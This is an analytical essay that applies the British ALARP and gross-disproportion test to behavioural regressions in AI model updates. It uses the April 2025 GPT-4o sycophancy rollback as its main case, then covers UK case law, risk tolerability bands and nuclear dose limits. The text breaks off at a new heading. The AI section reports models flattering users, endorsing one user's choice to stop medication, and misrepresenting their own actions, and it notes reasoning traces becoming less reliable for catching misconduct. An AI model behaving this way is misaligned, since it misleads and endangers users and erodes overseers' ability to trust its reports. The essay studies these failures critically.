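# The ALARP principle and gross disproportion as a test for behavioral regressions in AI model updates

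## The duty to reduce risk and the problem of model updates that behave worse

British law requires those who create risks at work to reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable. Risk specialists call this standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The statute uses the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP), which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, treats as equivalent. The standard presumes that the responsible party, the duty-holder, will take any measure that would make people safer. A duty-holder can refuse a measure only by showing gross disproportion, meaning that the money, time and trouble it requires would far outweigh, and not just somewhat outweigh, the risk it would remove.

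*ALARP "at a glance"*, HSE's guide for its own new staff, uses the example of a loud machine in a workshop to show that many decisions call for judgment. Ear defenders are cheap, but a supervisor has to spend time every day making sure that people wear them, and without them there is only a chance that someone loses hearing years later. Under ALARP, an employer who doesn't want to take a precaution has to justify leaving it out. HSE also gives two cases that need no judgment. It would be grossly disproportionate to spend £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees, but plainly not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

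The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 puts the duty on several parties. Employers owe it to their employees and to outsiders whom their business may affect. People who control a workplace owe it to others who come there to work. Anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an article for use at work must make it safe so far as is reasonably practicable, carry out the testing this requires, and send customers revised information if a serious risk emerges later. This supplier's duty is the Act's closest parallel to the position of a company that ships software and keeps changing it. Still, applying the test to a chatbot that has begun to flatter its users is an analogy, not a statement of current law.

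### How a chat model changes, and how it can get worse

A chat model begins as a base model, which is trained to predict text using a very large body of writing. Its developer then trains it further to behave as an assistant. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described its procedure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, it answers prompts, a set of reward signals rates the answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the resulting model.

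OpenAI repeats this further training for every major update. It had released five such updates to GPT-4o, then the default ChatGPT model, in about a year. Each one typically combined many small changes that staff had tested separately. A candidate then went through four kinds of check:

- offline evaluations, which score the model on fixed sets of problems and conversations
- hands-on sessions with experienced staff, which the company calls "vibe checks"
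- safety evaluations
- A/B tests, in which a small share of real users get the new version and the company compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's

Some results in this process are launch-blocking, meaning that one bad finding is enough to stop a release. In early 2025, OpenAI treated results as launch-blocking mostly when they concerned harms a malicious user might cause. It also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block releases.

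A behavioral regression is a worsening in a model's behavior compared with the version it replaces. The choice of baseline matters because a model can be better than last summer's version but worse than last month's, and a developer that updates often has several baselines to choose from.

This section concerns two kinds of regression, sycophancy and dishonesty. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. Dishonesty is when a model misrepresents itself or what it knows. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety document for that model, defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. In one test, OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about images. Graders classed 87% of o3's answers as deceptive, compared with 9% for the newer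 gpt-5-thinking. Such deception doesn't require flattery, and a model can praise a terrible business plan without misreporting anything it has done. Sycophancy and dishonesty overlap when a model abandons a correct answer because the user would prefer another.

Sycophancy covers more than one behavior. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 publicly available model snapshots from five lineages. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, but abandoning a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models and present in every model that had been through further training. Measurements in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) point to the fine-tuning stage in particular, where validation of the user rose sharply in every model family. Reward signals from user ratings are therefore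 only one route to a sycophantic model. Any update that repeats the later training can change how sycophantic a model is, and a test for one form of sycophancy may miss the other.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented regression of this kind reached ChatGPT users on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI, the update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, including an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably increased the sycophancy because people sometimes favor agreeable answers.

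Before launch, offline evaluations looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, so it had no score to compare with that impression. It had to decide whether a few people's unease justified holding back an update with good scores. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

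*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), cites four employees who said that users of the winning candidate, known internally as HH, were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and too lavish in its praise, and three employees recalled a chat channel in which that team discussed the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI gave a milder account, in which hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and some testers were more worried about tone and style. Both accounts can be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, but the warning sounds much more specific in the Times account than "slightly off". The reporters also noted that Anthropic, a competitor, had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022,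 so such a test was feasible.

The results ranged from absurd to dangerous. Four former US government technologists collected examples in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), including a reply that endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI wrote that the model had been validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

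Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored March version, called GG, was one of those that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had described as too sycophantic. They also report that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding, so the rollback also traded behavior against capability.

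On May 2 OpenAI pledged to formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as blocking concerns, and to stop launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals even when A/B tests looked good. Willison (2025), a software developer who commented on the company's account the same day, thought the biggest mistake had been letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. The pledge addresses that mistake but leaves open how bad a regression has to be to block a launch.

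### What became of the pledge

OpenAI has done at least part of the testing. Three months after the rollback, the Georgetown analysis criticized it for publishing only high-level summaries of its fixes and not arranging outside verification. In August 2025, the GPT-5 system card reported sycophancy scores, where lower is better, of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for its replacement, gpt-5-main. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic responses fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, which is a sensible remedy but makes any similar score a less independent check. In October, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company added emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models.

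The blocking half was first visibly tested within weeks. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told all staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. On November 12 OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in two variants, Instant and Thinking. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) disclosed that both scored slightly worse than the versions they replaced on OpenAI's offline tests of emotional reliance, and that Instant also scored worse on mental health. However, Instant still beat the August version on both measures, and Thinking had improved on emotional reliance in preliminary data from real use. OpenAI promised to keep investigating.

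I would not call this a clear breach. These tests measure behaviors closely related to sycophancy, not sycophancy itself, and a company can treat something as a blocking concern, review it and decide that it is too small to block a launch. But this does rule out reading the pledge to mean that any measured regression in this area stops a launch.

More recent releases fit the same pattern of fuller testing and disclosure without a stated threshold. OpenAI had not proactively announced its April 2025 update, but it published a safety document for an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, covering mental health and, for the first time, dedicated tests for users under 18. In September 2026, in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company's own staff use it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) links that step to the model's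 hacking ability and its capacity to act alone, so it is evidence that OpenAI will build blocking tests for behavior, though not that it has built one for flattery. OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra's written reasoning had become less reliable for catching misconduct. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often the pledge has stopped a launch, because an update that OpenAI held back would have no system card.

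### Three rules for a mixed update

"Launch-blocking" says that a finding can stop a release. A developer whose update is better at coding and worse at telling users unwelcome truths also needs a rule for when it should. Suppose the developer could remove the regression by retraining, by dropping one ingredient of the update or by waiting. Call the harm this would prevent *H*, and the sacrifice it would take *S*, both in the same units. Three rules are available:

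- The no-regression rule: fix the problem before release, whatever *S* is.
- The par rule: fix it only if *H* is greater than *S*.
- The tilted rule: fix it unless *S* is greater than *d* × *H*, where *d* is a disproportion factor larger than 1.

In a hypothetical case where the fix costs £3 million and prevents £1 million of harm, the no-regression rule requires the fix but the par rule does not. The tilted rule requires it if *d* is 5 but not if *d* is 2.

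The no-regression rule is the easiest to state and enforce, and it leaves developers under commercial pressure no room to argue for exceptions. But modern releases go through so many tests that some scores will fall by chance. OpenAI attributed several of gpt-5-main's lower safety scores to noise, but acknowledged that two of the drops, on threatening hate and on sexual exploitation, were statistically significant. A strict ban needs some way to distinguish real declines from noise, and even then it would block a large improvement because of a tiny real loss.

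The par rule, which is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, avoids that, but it works badly when one side of the comparison is much easier to measure than the other. The April 2025 decision looks to me like an informal version of it, with user ratings and test scores weighed against a hunch.

The tilted rule still allows trade-offs, but it gives safety extra weight and requires the developer to justify leaving the problem in place. ALARP is the best-developed example. HSE says that, unlike in standard cost-benefit analysis, a measure can be reasonably practicable even when its costs outweigh its benefits, and that the larger the initial risk, the greater the disproportion a duty-holder may have to accept. HSE also warns its staff that no simple formula settles the matter, so the *d* above is a simplification. Unlike a new rule for chatbots, ALARP is backed by a statute that has imposed it across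 British workplaces since 1974 and a judicial test that goes back to a 1949 coal mining case.

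## What the courts mean by reasonably practicable

The 1974 Act does not define "reasonably practicable", so the definition has come from judges. HSE still gives its staff the one from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a compensation claim that the Court of Appeal decided in 1949.

### The computation in Edwards

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when a large amount of material fell from its side and killed him. The side was very hard fireclay, and the mine's operator, the National Coal Board, had not supported it with timber or lining. A fossilized tree inside the clay formed a "glassy slant", a slippery surface that does not bind to the material next to it.

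The Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. According to a short case summary, CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), an owner who failed to do so could escape civil liability only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to prevent the breach. The National Coal Board argued that the roadway at issue had seemed strong and firm, and that if it had to support this one, it would have to support every roadway in every mine, which would cost too much. The court rejected that comparison. The Board had to support only the roadways that needed it, and it had never assessed which ones did.

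Lord Justice Asquith explained that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the "quantum of risk" against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner escapes liability by showing a gross disproportion between the two, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice".

Asquith added that the owner has to make this computation before the accident. A death therefore does not prove that a precaution was reasonably practicable, because the owner had to decide without knowing that the roof would fall. But an owner who never made the computation will find it hard to show what the result would have been. A developer that released an update without measuring sycophancy would have the same difficulty, because it could not show that the regression was small.

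The courts consider what a measure costs, but not whether the owner can afford it. The lawyers Elliott and Appleby quote a leading sentencing case, *R v Howe* (1999), in which the Court of Appeal reasoned that if affordability counted, employees of a small firm would face greater risk than those of a large one.

Elliott and Appleby also argue that Edwards is weaker authority than its fame suggests. Asquith acknowledged that the court had too little evidence about the risk and the sacrifice, so it never compared them. The criticism is fair for the word "gross", which didn't affect the result. It doesn't weaken the rule on who has to produce the evidence, because the Board lost for failing to produce it.

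### Marshall v Gotham and precautions that might not work

Five years later, the House of Lords, then the highest British court, considered the same phrase in *Marshall v Gotham Co. Ld* (1954). A mine roof had fallen because of "slickenside", an unusual geological condition that no known method could detect before a fall. The company tapped its roofs to test them but did not prop them. Regulations from 1938 required it to make the roof secure so far as was reasonably practicable, and the claimant argued that this meant no more than "practicable". On that reading, the company should have propped every roof, because doing so was practicable.

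The judges disagreed, and the company won. Lord Mance later summarized their reasoning in the UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011). Lord Reid's starting point was that an owner must take a practicable precaution unless doing so would be unreasonable in the whole circumstances. He then weighed four circumstances:

- The danger was a very rare one.
- Propping would have involved considerable trouble and expense, though not a prohibitive amount.
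- Props would not have given anything like complete protection.
- They would have given miners a false sense of security.

Only one of these factors is about cost. A precaution that works badly, or that makes people careless, can fail Lord Reid's test even if it is affordable. Lord Keith went further and doubted that a court could decide what is reasonably practicable solely by comparing the risk with the sacrifice.

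Elliott and Appleby point out that none of the five judges used the phrase "gross disproportion", although two referred to Asquith's judgment. Lord Oaksey asked only whether the time, trouble and expense were "disproportionate to the risk involved". Their omission of "gross" does not show that they rejected it. After 1954, a lawyer could cite Edwards for a heavily weighted test or Marshall for a broader inquiry into what was reasonable.

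### The burden of proof in the 1974 Act

The 1974 Act moved the phrase from mining law into a general criminal statute. Sections 2 and 3 set out an employer's duties to staff and to outsiders. Courts can punish a breach of either duty with an unlimited fine, and since 2009 they can also imprison convicted individuals for up to two years.

In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords treated both sections as duties to achieve a result. An employer that exposes people to a material risk is in breach unless it can show that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Lord Hope limited the duty to risks that a reasonable person would appreciate and guard against, and said that the law does not aim for an entirely risk-free environment. Elliott and Appleby complain, with some reason, that the court gave no guidance on what "reasonably practicable" means.

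Section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* puts the burden of proof on the accused, who must show that it was not reasonably practicable "to do more than was in fact done". In criminal law, the prosecution normally has to prove every part of its case. In Hansard (1975), the official record of Parliament, an MP asked the government to move the burden to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused because defendants "will already have considered" what was practicable as part of their duty. His reasoning matches Asquith's, since a duty-holder that has to do the computation in advance should already have the evidence.

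Stewart (2007), in *The Oracle has spoken*, a commentary for Scottish lawyers, described the defence as hardly ever effective for employers charged under section 2. But employers with a convincing defence may never be prosecuted, so a low success rate among those charged is weak evidence of how strict the test is.

### The European Commission's challenge

The European Commission thought that even this narrow defence went too far. A 1989 European directive gave employers a duty to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work". According to its preamble, safety should not be subordinate to purely economic considerations. The Commission took Britain to the European Court of Justice in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007).

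The Commission accepted that no workplace can be absolutely safe, but argued that employers should be responsible for the consequences of any harmful event at work, whether or not they had been negligent. The only exceptions would be those in the directive, for unforeseeable circumstances outside the employer's control and exceptional events that no amount of care could have prevented. British law let an employer avoid liability by proving that a precaution would have been grossly disproportionate to the risk, an exception the directive did not contain. The Commission also relied on the drafting history, since negotiators had rejected a British and Irish request to include the words "reasonably practicable".

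Britain replied that the directive told employers to provide a safe workplace but left each country to decide who should be liable, and how, if an employer failed to do so. It also argued that its defence was narrow, because an employer had to show a gross disproportion and an insignificant risk, and courts would ignore the employer's financial position. Britain added that criminal penalties deter employers better than damages, which they can insure against.

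The court accepted the distinction between duty and liability. The directive imposed a general duty of safety without specifying any form of liability, so the Commission could not read no-fault liability into it. Negotiators had suggested the British wording to solve a problem that an absolute duty would cause in common-law systems, and the judges found that its omission from the directive did not prove that employers were liable without fault.

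The Commission's other complaint was that the British wording weakened the duty itself, not just the liability for breaking it. According to an extract from the judgment in the Global Health and Human Rights Database, the court answered that the effect of a qualification depends on what the duty contains, and that the Commission had not explained the duty's content clearly enough.

The court decided only that the Commission had not proved its case. It did not approve weighing money against safety, although HSE's *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007), a news release from the same day, presented the ruling as upholding a key element of British law. Stewart attributed the Commission's failure to its inability to contest the British government's account of its own legal system. McDonald, in *Being reasonable*, warned that the matter might not be over, because the court's adviser, Advocate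 General Mengozzi, had expressed reservations about how wide a defence such clauses may allow. Britain has since left the European Union, so the case now matters most as a record of the government telling a court in 2007 that the test was gross disproportion.

### Baker v Quantum and the "unjustified gloss"

Four years later, a senior British judge rejected that answer. Mrs Baker started work in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory in 1971, at 15, and spent 18 years in noise of about 85 decibels, averaged over an eight-hour day. The noise left her with slight hearing loss and contributed a little to her tinnitus. A government code of practice from 1972 set the limit at 90 decibels. Decibels are logarithmic, so noise at 90 carries about three times the energy of noise at 85. But the code warned that staying within the limit would not remove all risk, because some people are much more susceptible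 than others.

Mrs Baker relied partly on the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to keep workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable. The trial judge rejected her claim because her employer had met the standard of the day, but the Court of Appeal reversed this decision in 2009. Old Square Chambers' *Baker v. Quantum* (2009), a note by the barristers' chambers that represented her, sets out Lady Justice Smith's reasoning. A British Standard published in 1976 had made it possible to estimate how many workers would lose hearing at a given noise level. Smith reasoned that employers should have taken expert advice and then provided ear protection by January 1978, unless this required a grossly disproportionate sacrifice. A merely disproportionate sacrifice was not enough to excuse them. Employers had no defence because ear protection was neither difficult nor expensive to provide.

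The UK Supreme Court restored the trial judge's decision in April 2011 by three votes to two. Lords Mance, Dyson and Saville held that whether a workplace is "safe" depends on the knowledge and standards of the time, and that an average employer could rely on the official code until the late 1980s. Two companies should have acted sooner, by the beginning of 1985, because they understood by early 1983 that noise below 90 decibels would damage some workers' hearing.

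Lords Kerr and Clarke dissented. They thought the code's warning should have prompted employers to find out how many of their workers were at risk. A noise consultant had agreed at trial that he advised employers on how to comply with the code, not on how to avoid foreseeable harm. Lord Kerr thought employers had a duty to ask how to avoid that harm. He also held that the defence requires a gross disproportion, which nobody could show when ear defenders cost so little.

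Smith had written that there must be "at least a substantial disproportion" before an employer can refuse a precaution. In paragraph 84 of the judgment, Lord Mance called this "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording", meaning a judge's addition to the words of the statute. The Act required an employer only to show that it had done all that was reasonably practicable. Lord Mance's objection to "substantial" applies with more force to "gross".

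In English law, a court's reasoning binds lower courts only where the decision depended on it, though other remarks may be persuasive. Mance had already decided that the workplace was safe by the standards of its time, and he acknowledged that the meaning of "reasonably practicable" did not strictly arise. Lord Dyson also said that the question did not arise. He adopted paragraphs 82 and 83 of Mance's judgment, which concern the standards of the day and Marshall, but did not mention paragraph 84. Lord Saville agreed with both colleagues in general terms. Kerr expressly endorsed gross disproportion, and Clarke relied on the passage in which he did so. One judge was clearly against the heavier test, one agreed with him in general terms, one expressed no view and two were in favor, so there was no clear majority for abandoning it.

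Lawyers have nevertheless given the remark more weight than that. In *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, Nail (2025) welcomed a proposal to drop "gross" from the law and wrote that "the Court said" the test was an unjustified gloss. The sentence he quotes includes the words "in my view", so it is one judge's opinion. Elliott and Appleby correctly attribute the remark to Mance, but conclude that "gross" has no basis in law or logic. HSE still applies gross disproportion, on a page it updated in July 2024.

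The Court of Appeal could have settled the matter later in 2011, in two criminal appeals known as *Tangerine* and *Veolia*. It held that Baker was relevant to sections 2 and 3 of the 1974 Act, mainly on whether a risk has to be foreseeable. According to Elliott and Appleby, it said only that reasonable practicability depends on all the circumstances, principally how foreseeable and serious the injury is and what the precaution would involve. Neither wording is therefore settled law, although the regulator supports the heavier test.

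Mance's best argument is that Parliament could have written "grossly disproportionate" and did not. He also worried that Smith's approach would require employers to deal with every risk above the trivial unless the trouble and cost were prohibitive. This worry seems overstated. Gross disproportion is relative to the risk, so an employer can refuse a fairly cheap precaution if the danger is small enough.

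Elliott and Appleby also argue that, because a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, it should take a worse lapse to commit a crime than to owe compensation, and that a high bar for refusing precautions does the reverse. This is unpersuasive because section 40 requires the accused to prove that a precaution was not reasonably practicable, rather than requiring the prosecution to prove that it was. Parliament chose to make the defence hard for the accused, though it did not say how large a disproportion the accused must prove.

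### Disproportionate or grossly disproportionate

A hypothetical mine shows when the missing word matters. Suppose one stretch of roadway has a 1 in 20 chance of a rockfall that would kill one miner, and the owner values preventing a death at £2 million. The expected harm is £100,000. Timber supports would eliminate the risk.

| Cost of the supports | If "disproportionate" is enough | If it must be "grossly disproportionate" |
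|---|---|---|
| £80,000 | Owner must install them | Owner must install them |
| £150,000 | Owner may refuse | Owner must probably install them |
| £5 million | Owner may refuse | Owner may refuse |

The two wordings give different results only in the middle row, where the sacrifice exceeds the benefit but not by much. Without "gross", the tilted rule comes close to the par rule of ordinary cost-benefit analysis. This difference assumes that "disproportionate" describes any sacrifice greater than the benefit. A court might instead require a clear mismatch, which would bring the two tests closer together.

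How the owner describes the measure can matter more than the adverb. Suppose that the mine has 40 such stretches, that supports for each cost £150,000, and that the other 39 are sound enough to add only £100,000 of expected harm in total. Supporting all 40 would cost £6 million and prevent £200,000 of expected harm, a ratio of 30 to 1. For the weak stretch alone, the ratio is 1.5 to 1. In Edwards, the Coal Board relied on the cost of supporting every roadway, and the court answered by separating the roadways that needed support from those that did not.

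The burden of proof also accounts for some of the strictness that people attribute to "gross". If the owner never surveyed the weak stretch, the chance of a fatal fall could be anywhere from 1 in 50 to 1 in 10. The expected harm would then lie between £40,000 and £200,000, so the £150,000 supports might or might not be worth their cost. An owner with no evidence to narrow the range cannot prove that the sacrifice is disproportionate, let alone grossly so, and has to install the supports under either wording. Lord Dyson thought that the burden of proof would decide few cases, but it decided Edwards because the Board had not done the computation.

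## Intolerable, tolerable and broadly acceptable risk

Asquith's computation compares a risk of any size with the sacrifice needed to avert it. It sets no level at which a risk is too high to run at all, or too low for an inspector to spend time on. HSE set both levels decades later, in a policy that came out of the debate over nuclear power.

### From Sizewell B to every industry

In 1987 Sir Frank Layfield reported on the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station in Suffolk. He recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the tolerable levels of individual and social risk from nuclear power stations. HSE published its Tolerability of Risk framework in 1988 and revised it in 1992. In 2001 it extended the framework to all industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (R2P2).

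*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a taskforce report to the prime minister, points out that the duty to reduce risk is law, but the framework is only the policy of HSE and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). HSE is now republishing the policy as web pages and says it does not intend to change the principles.

### What each region demands

HSE divides risk into three regions, which differ in what the duty-holder has to do. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes them in detail. The document, since withdrawn, was for inspectors of sites that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals.

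In the intolerable region, a duty-holder cannot show that its risk is ALARP and has to reduce it almost irrespective of cost. In the tolerable region, it has to make a site-specific case that explains what more it could do and why it has not done it. It lists the measures that might reduce the risk, then applies the gross disproportion test to each one that looks reasonable on engineering grounds. The analysis has to be more thorough as the risk approaches the intolerable boundary. In the broadly acceptable region, the duty-holder can usually rely on codes, standards and established good practice, as long as they are up to date and relevant to the operation.

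R2P2 calls a risk tolerable when people are prepared to run it for the sake of a benefit, on the understanding that someone has assessed it properly, keeps it ALARP and reviews it from time to time. A review can reopen the question of whether a risk is ALARP, because new knowledge or a new technique may make a further measure practicable.

The boundaries are annual risks of death. ONR repeats R2P2's figures in the 2026 draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, the guidance its inspectors use:

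| Boundary | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Between intolerable and tolerable | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Between tolerable and broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 a year | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |

The upper figure for workers is high. An employer who exposed 1,000 people to that risk could expect one death a year, and someone who worked there for 40 years would have about a 4% chance of dying from the job. The tolerable region is also wide. For workers, the highest risk in it is 1,000 times the lowest, and for the public it is 100 times the lowest. The boundaries alone therefore settle few cases, and the rest depend on the ALARP test.

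ONR adds that the figures came from actual industrial data. A duty-holder should therefore compare them with its best estimate of a risk, because a deliberately pessimistic estimate could put an ordinary activity in the wrong region.

### Individual and societal risk

All four figures in the table measure individual risk, the chance that a given person dies in a year. HSE assesses it for a hypothetical person at greatest risk, such as someone living next to the site. Societal risk covers how often an accident might happen and how many people it would affect. For accidents that could kill 100 or more people through radiation, immediately or eventually, ONR's draft puts the upper boundary at 1 in 100,000 a year and the lower at 1 in 10 million.

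A plant can pose little risk to any one person and still exceed ONR's upper boundary for societal risk. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 50,000 chance each year of an accident that would spread radiation over 2 million people and eventually kill 200 of them. Each person's annual risk of being killed is 1 in 50,000 multiplied by 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 500 million, which is far inside the broadly acceptable region. But the accident is twice as likely as the societal boundary allows. Someone who assessed only individual risk would miss this problem, and the same would happen with a rare harm spread across hundreds of millions of chatbot users.

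HSE also distinguishes societal risk from societal concern, which includes public outcry, political reaction and loss of confidence in the regulator. According to R2P2, these concerns often affect whether people find an activity unacceptable far more than individual risk does. They are also much harder to quantify.

HSE has been less firm about societal risk than about individual risk. In the chemical-site guidance, it called the top region for societal risk "uncomfortably high", but its policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks. It asked operators to take cheap measures voluntarily and to consider larger ones when a plant was due for replacement. Yet in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, also withdrawn, HSE told inspectors of hazardous installations that an operator must adopt a measure if either kind of risk makes it reasonably practicable. The two documents are compatible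 only if the duty covered both kinds of risk and HSE chose to enforce it only for individual risk.

A safeguard can also move risk from one group to another. HSE's example is a company that replaces a bulk tank of a hazardous substance with drums. The neighbors are safer because a single leak would release less, but workers now have to change the drums. HSE expects the company to subtract the added risk to workers, to the extent that the company controls that risk, from the benefit to the neighbors.

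### From a risk of death to a dose of radiation

Nuclear regulators have converted the boundaries of the tolerable region into figures that inspectors can use, because an inspector can measure radiation at a site fence but not a one-in-a-million chance of death. A Basic Safety Level (BSL) marks the top of the region, and a Basic Safety Objective (BSO) marks the bottom. ONR's principles have contained nine pairs of BSLs and BSOs, some expressed as doses and others as the frequencies of accidents of a given severity.

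The conversion depends on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose of radiation carries some risk, however small, and that the risk rises in proportion to the dose. Scientists measure dose in sieverts (Sv) or thousandths of a sievert (mSv). Under the model, each sievert adds 5 percentage points to a person's chance of eventually dying of cancer. To find the dose that corresponds to the lower boundary for the public, divide the risk by the risk per sievert:

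0.000001 ÷ 0.05 per Sv = 0.00002 Sv = 0.02 mSv

ONR adopted 0.02 mSv a year as the BSO for anyone outside a nuclear site during normal operation. The risk calculation assigns all the risk of death from a year's dose to that year, although a cancer caused by the dose would usually kill many years later.

Running the same arithmetic in reverse shows what other doses imply.

| Annual dose | mSv | Implied risk of death |
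|---|---|---|
| Legal limit and BSL for radiation workers | 20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| BSO for radiation workers | 1 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Legal limit and BSL for the public | 1 | 1 in 20,000 |
| BSO for the public | 0.02 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Average person in the UK, all sources | 2.6 | about 1 in 7,700 |

The workers' limit matches R2P2's upper boundary, and the public limit is twice as strict as R2P2 requires. But the workers' BSO implies a risk 50 times the one-in-a-million boundary. Regulators clearly did not derive every target by the same division, and the argument about excessive strictness is strongest for the figure for the public.

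That argument begins with the 0.02 mSv in the last row. *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government's response to Fingleton, called this figure overly conservative because the average person receives 130 times as much. Nearly all of that dose comes from natural radiation and medical procedures. Fingleton gives an average of 8.3 mSv for Cornwall, where radon gas is common, and about 0.08 mSv for one transatlantic flight, which is four years' worth of the BSO. World Nuclear News' *New approach to very low radiation doses needed, says nuclear industry* (2026) reports that World Nuclear Association, an industry body, complains of a "double standard" in which regulators control tiny planned doses but not those from food, the environment or flying.

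The comparison doesn't prove the target wrong, though it makes the target look small. On the same model, the average dose implies a risk above R2P2's upper boundary for the public. That doesn't make living in Britain intolerable under the framework, which governs only the risk that an employer adds to what is already there. People put up with radon partly because it is hard to avoid, which is a poor reason to accept an extra dose that a company could cheaply prevent. Whether ALARP requires the company to prevent that dose depends on what prevention would cost.

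Fingleton gives better evidence elsewhere. International radiation experts recommend planning for a public dose of no more than 0.3 mSv a year from a single source, and operators in Canada and Japan typically use 0.1 to 0.3 mSv. When British regulators updated their principles in 2006, they lowered the dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, even though estimates of the risk had not changed significantly. If regulators lower a target whenever the industry improves, it no longer tracks what the public finds acceptable.

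Some critics also reject the linear model and believe very small doses do no harm. If they are right, the division above has no meaning at 0.02 mSv. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, which sets the international system, acknowledges the uncertainty but still supports the model, and the British government has said it will not revise the model.

Defenders of the BSOs reply that the BSOs only mark the point where inspectors should stop pressing for more. Fingleton answers that ONR also described them as reflecting "modern standards and expectations", so companies and inspectors treated them as targets. The name "objective" probably encouraged this. In July 2026 ONR (2026) proposed to rename them "Regulatory Focus Levels", to state that they are not targets for duty-holders, and to raise the public figure from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv. It planned to publish final principles by the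 end of the year and to update its risk framework once it had the findings of a government panel on tolerability.

ONR justified the new figure of 0.1 mSv by reference to doses around nuclear sites and how accurately they can be measured, so the figure is no longer a conversion of the risk boundary into a dose. On the linear model, 0.1 mSv implies a risk of 1 in 200,000, which is five times the one-in-a-million boundary that the same draft repeats from R2P2. The new figure may still be a sensible point for inspectors to stop.

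### Whether the duty continues below the lower boundary

The 1974 Act contains no exemption for companies whose risk is broadly acceptable. Under ONR's existing policy, as Fingleton describes it, an inspector may stop at the BSO, but the law still requires the duty-holder to meet a higher standard of safety if that is reasonably practicable.

Suppose a factory exposes each of 10,000 neighbors to a 1 in 2 million annual risk of death, half the lower boundary. Together they face 0.005 expected deaths a year. At £2 million per death prevented, as in the mine example, eliminating that risk is worth £10,000 a year. A £500 valve that eliminated it would clearly be reasonably practicable, even though each neighbor's risk is too low to have drawn an inspector's attention.

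In practice, HSE has come close to treating the boundary as an end point. Its chemical-site guidance assumed that further measures in this region were not reasonably practicable if the operator followed relevant good practice, but it still asked operators at least to consider obvious and cheap measures, which would include the valve. In its guidance on hazardous installations, HSE stated that suitable good practice removes the need for a duty-holder to weigh risks and costs explicitly, "but not the legal duty".

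Others want the end point to be official. The Hazards Forum, in *Risk regulation and innovation*, describes risk below a threshold as "intrinsically ALARP" and thinks one line of justification should be enough. Fingleton decided against a fixed safe harbor and instead proposed that ministers direct regulators to deem broadly acceptable risks ALARP unless there are strong and compelling reasons not to. Such a direction would govern how regulators work without changing the wording of the Act.

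The legal duty still applies below the boundary, but inspectors rarely press it. Under ONR's draft, they should not seek further improvements below a Regulatory Focus Level as long as the risk estimate is credible.

### Exceptions above the upper boundary

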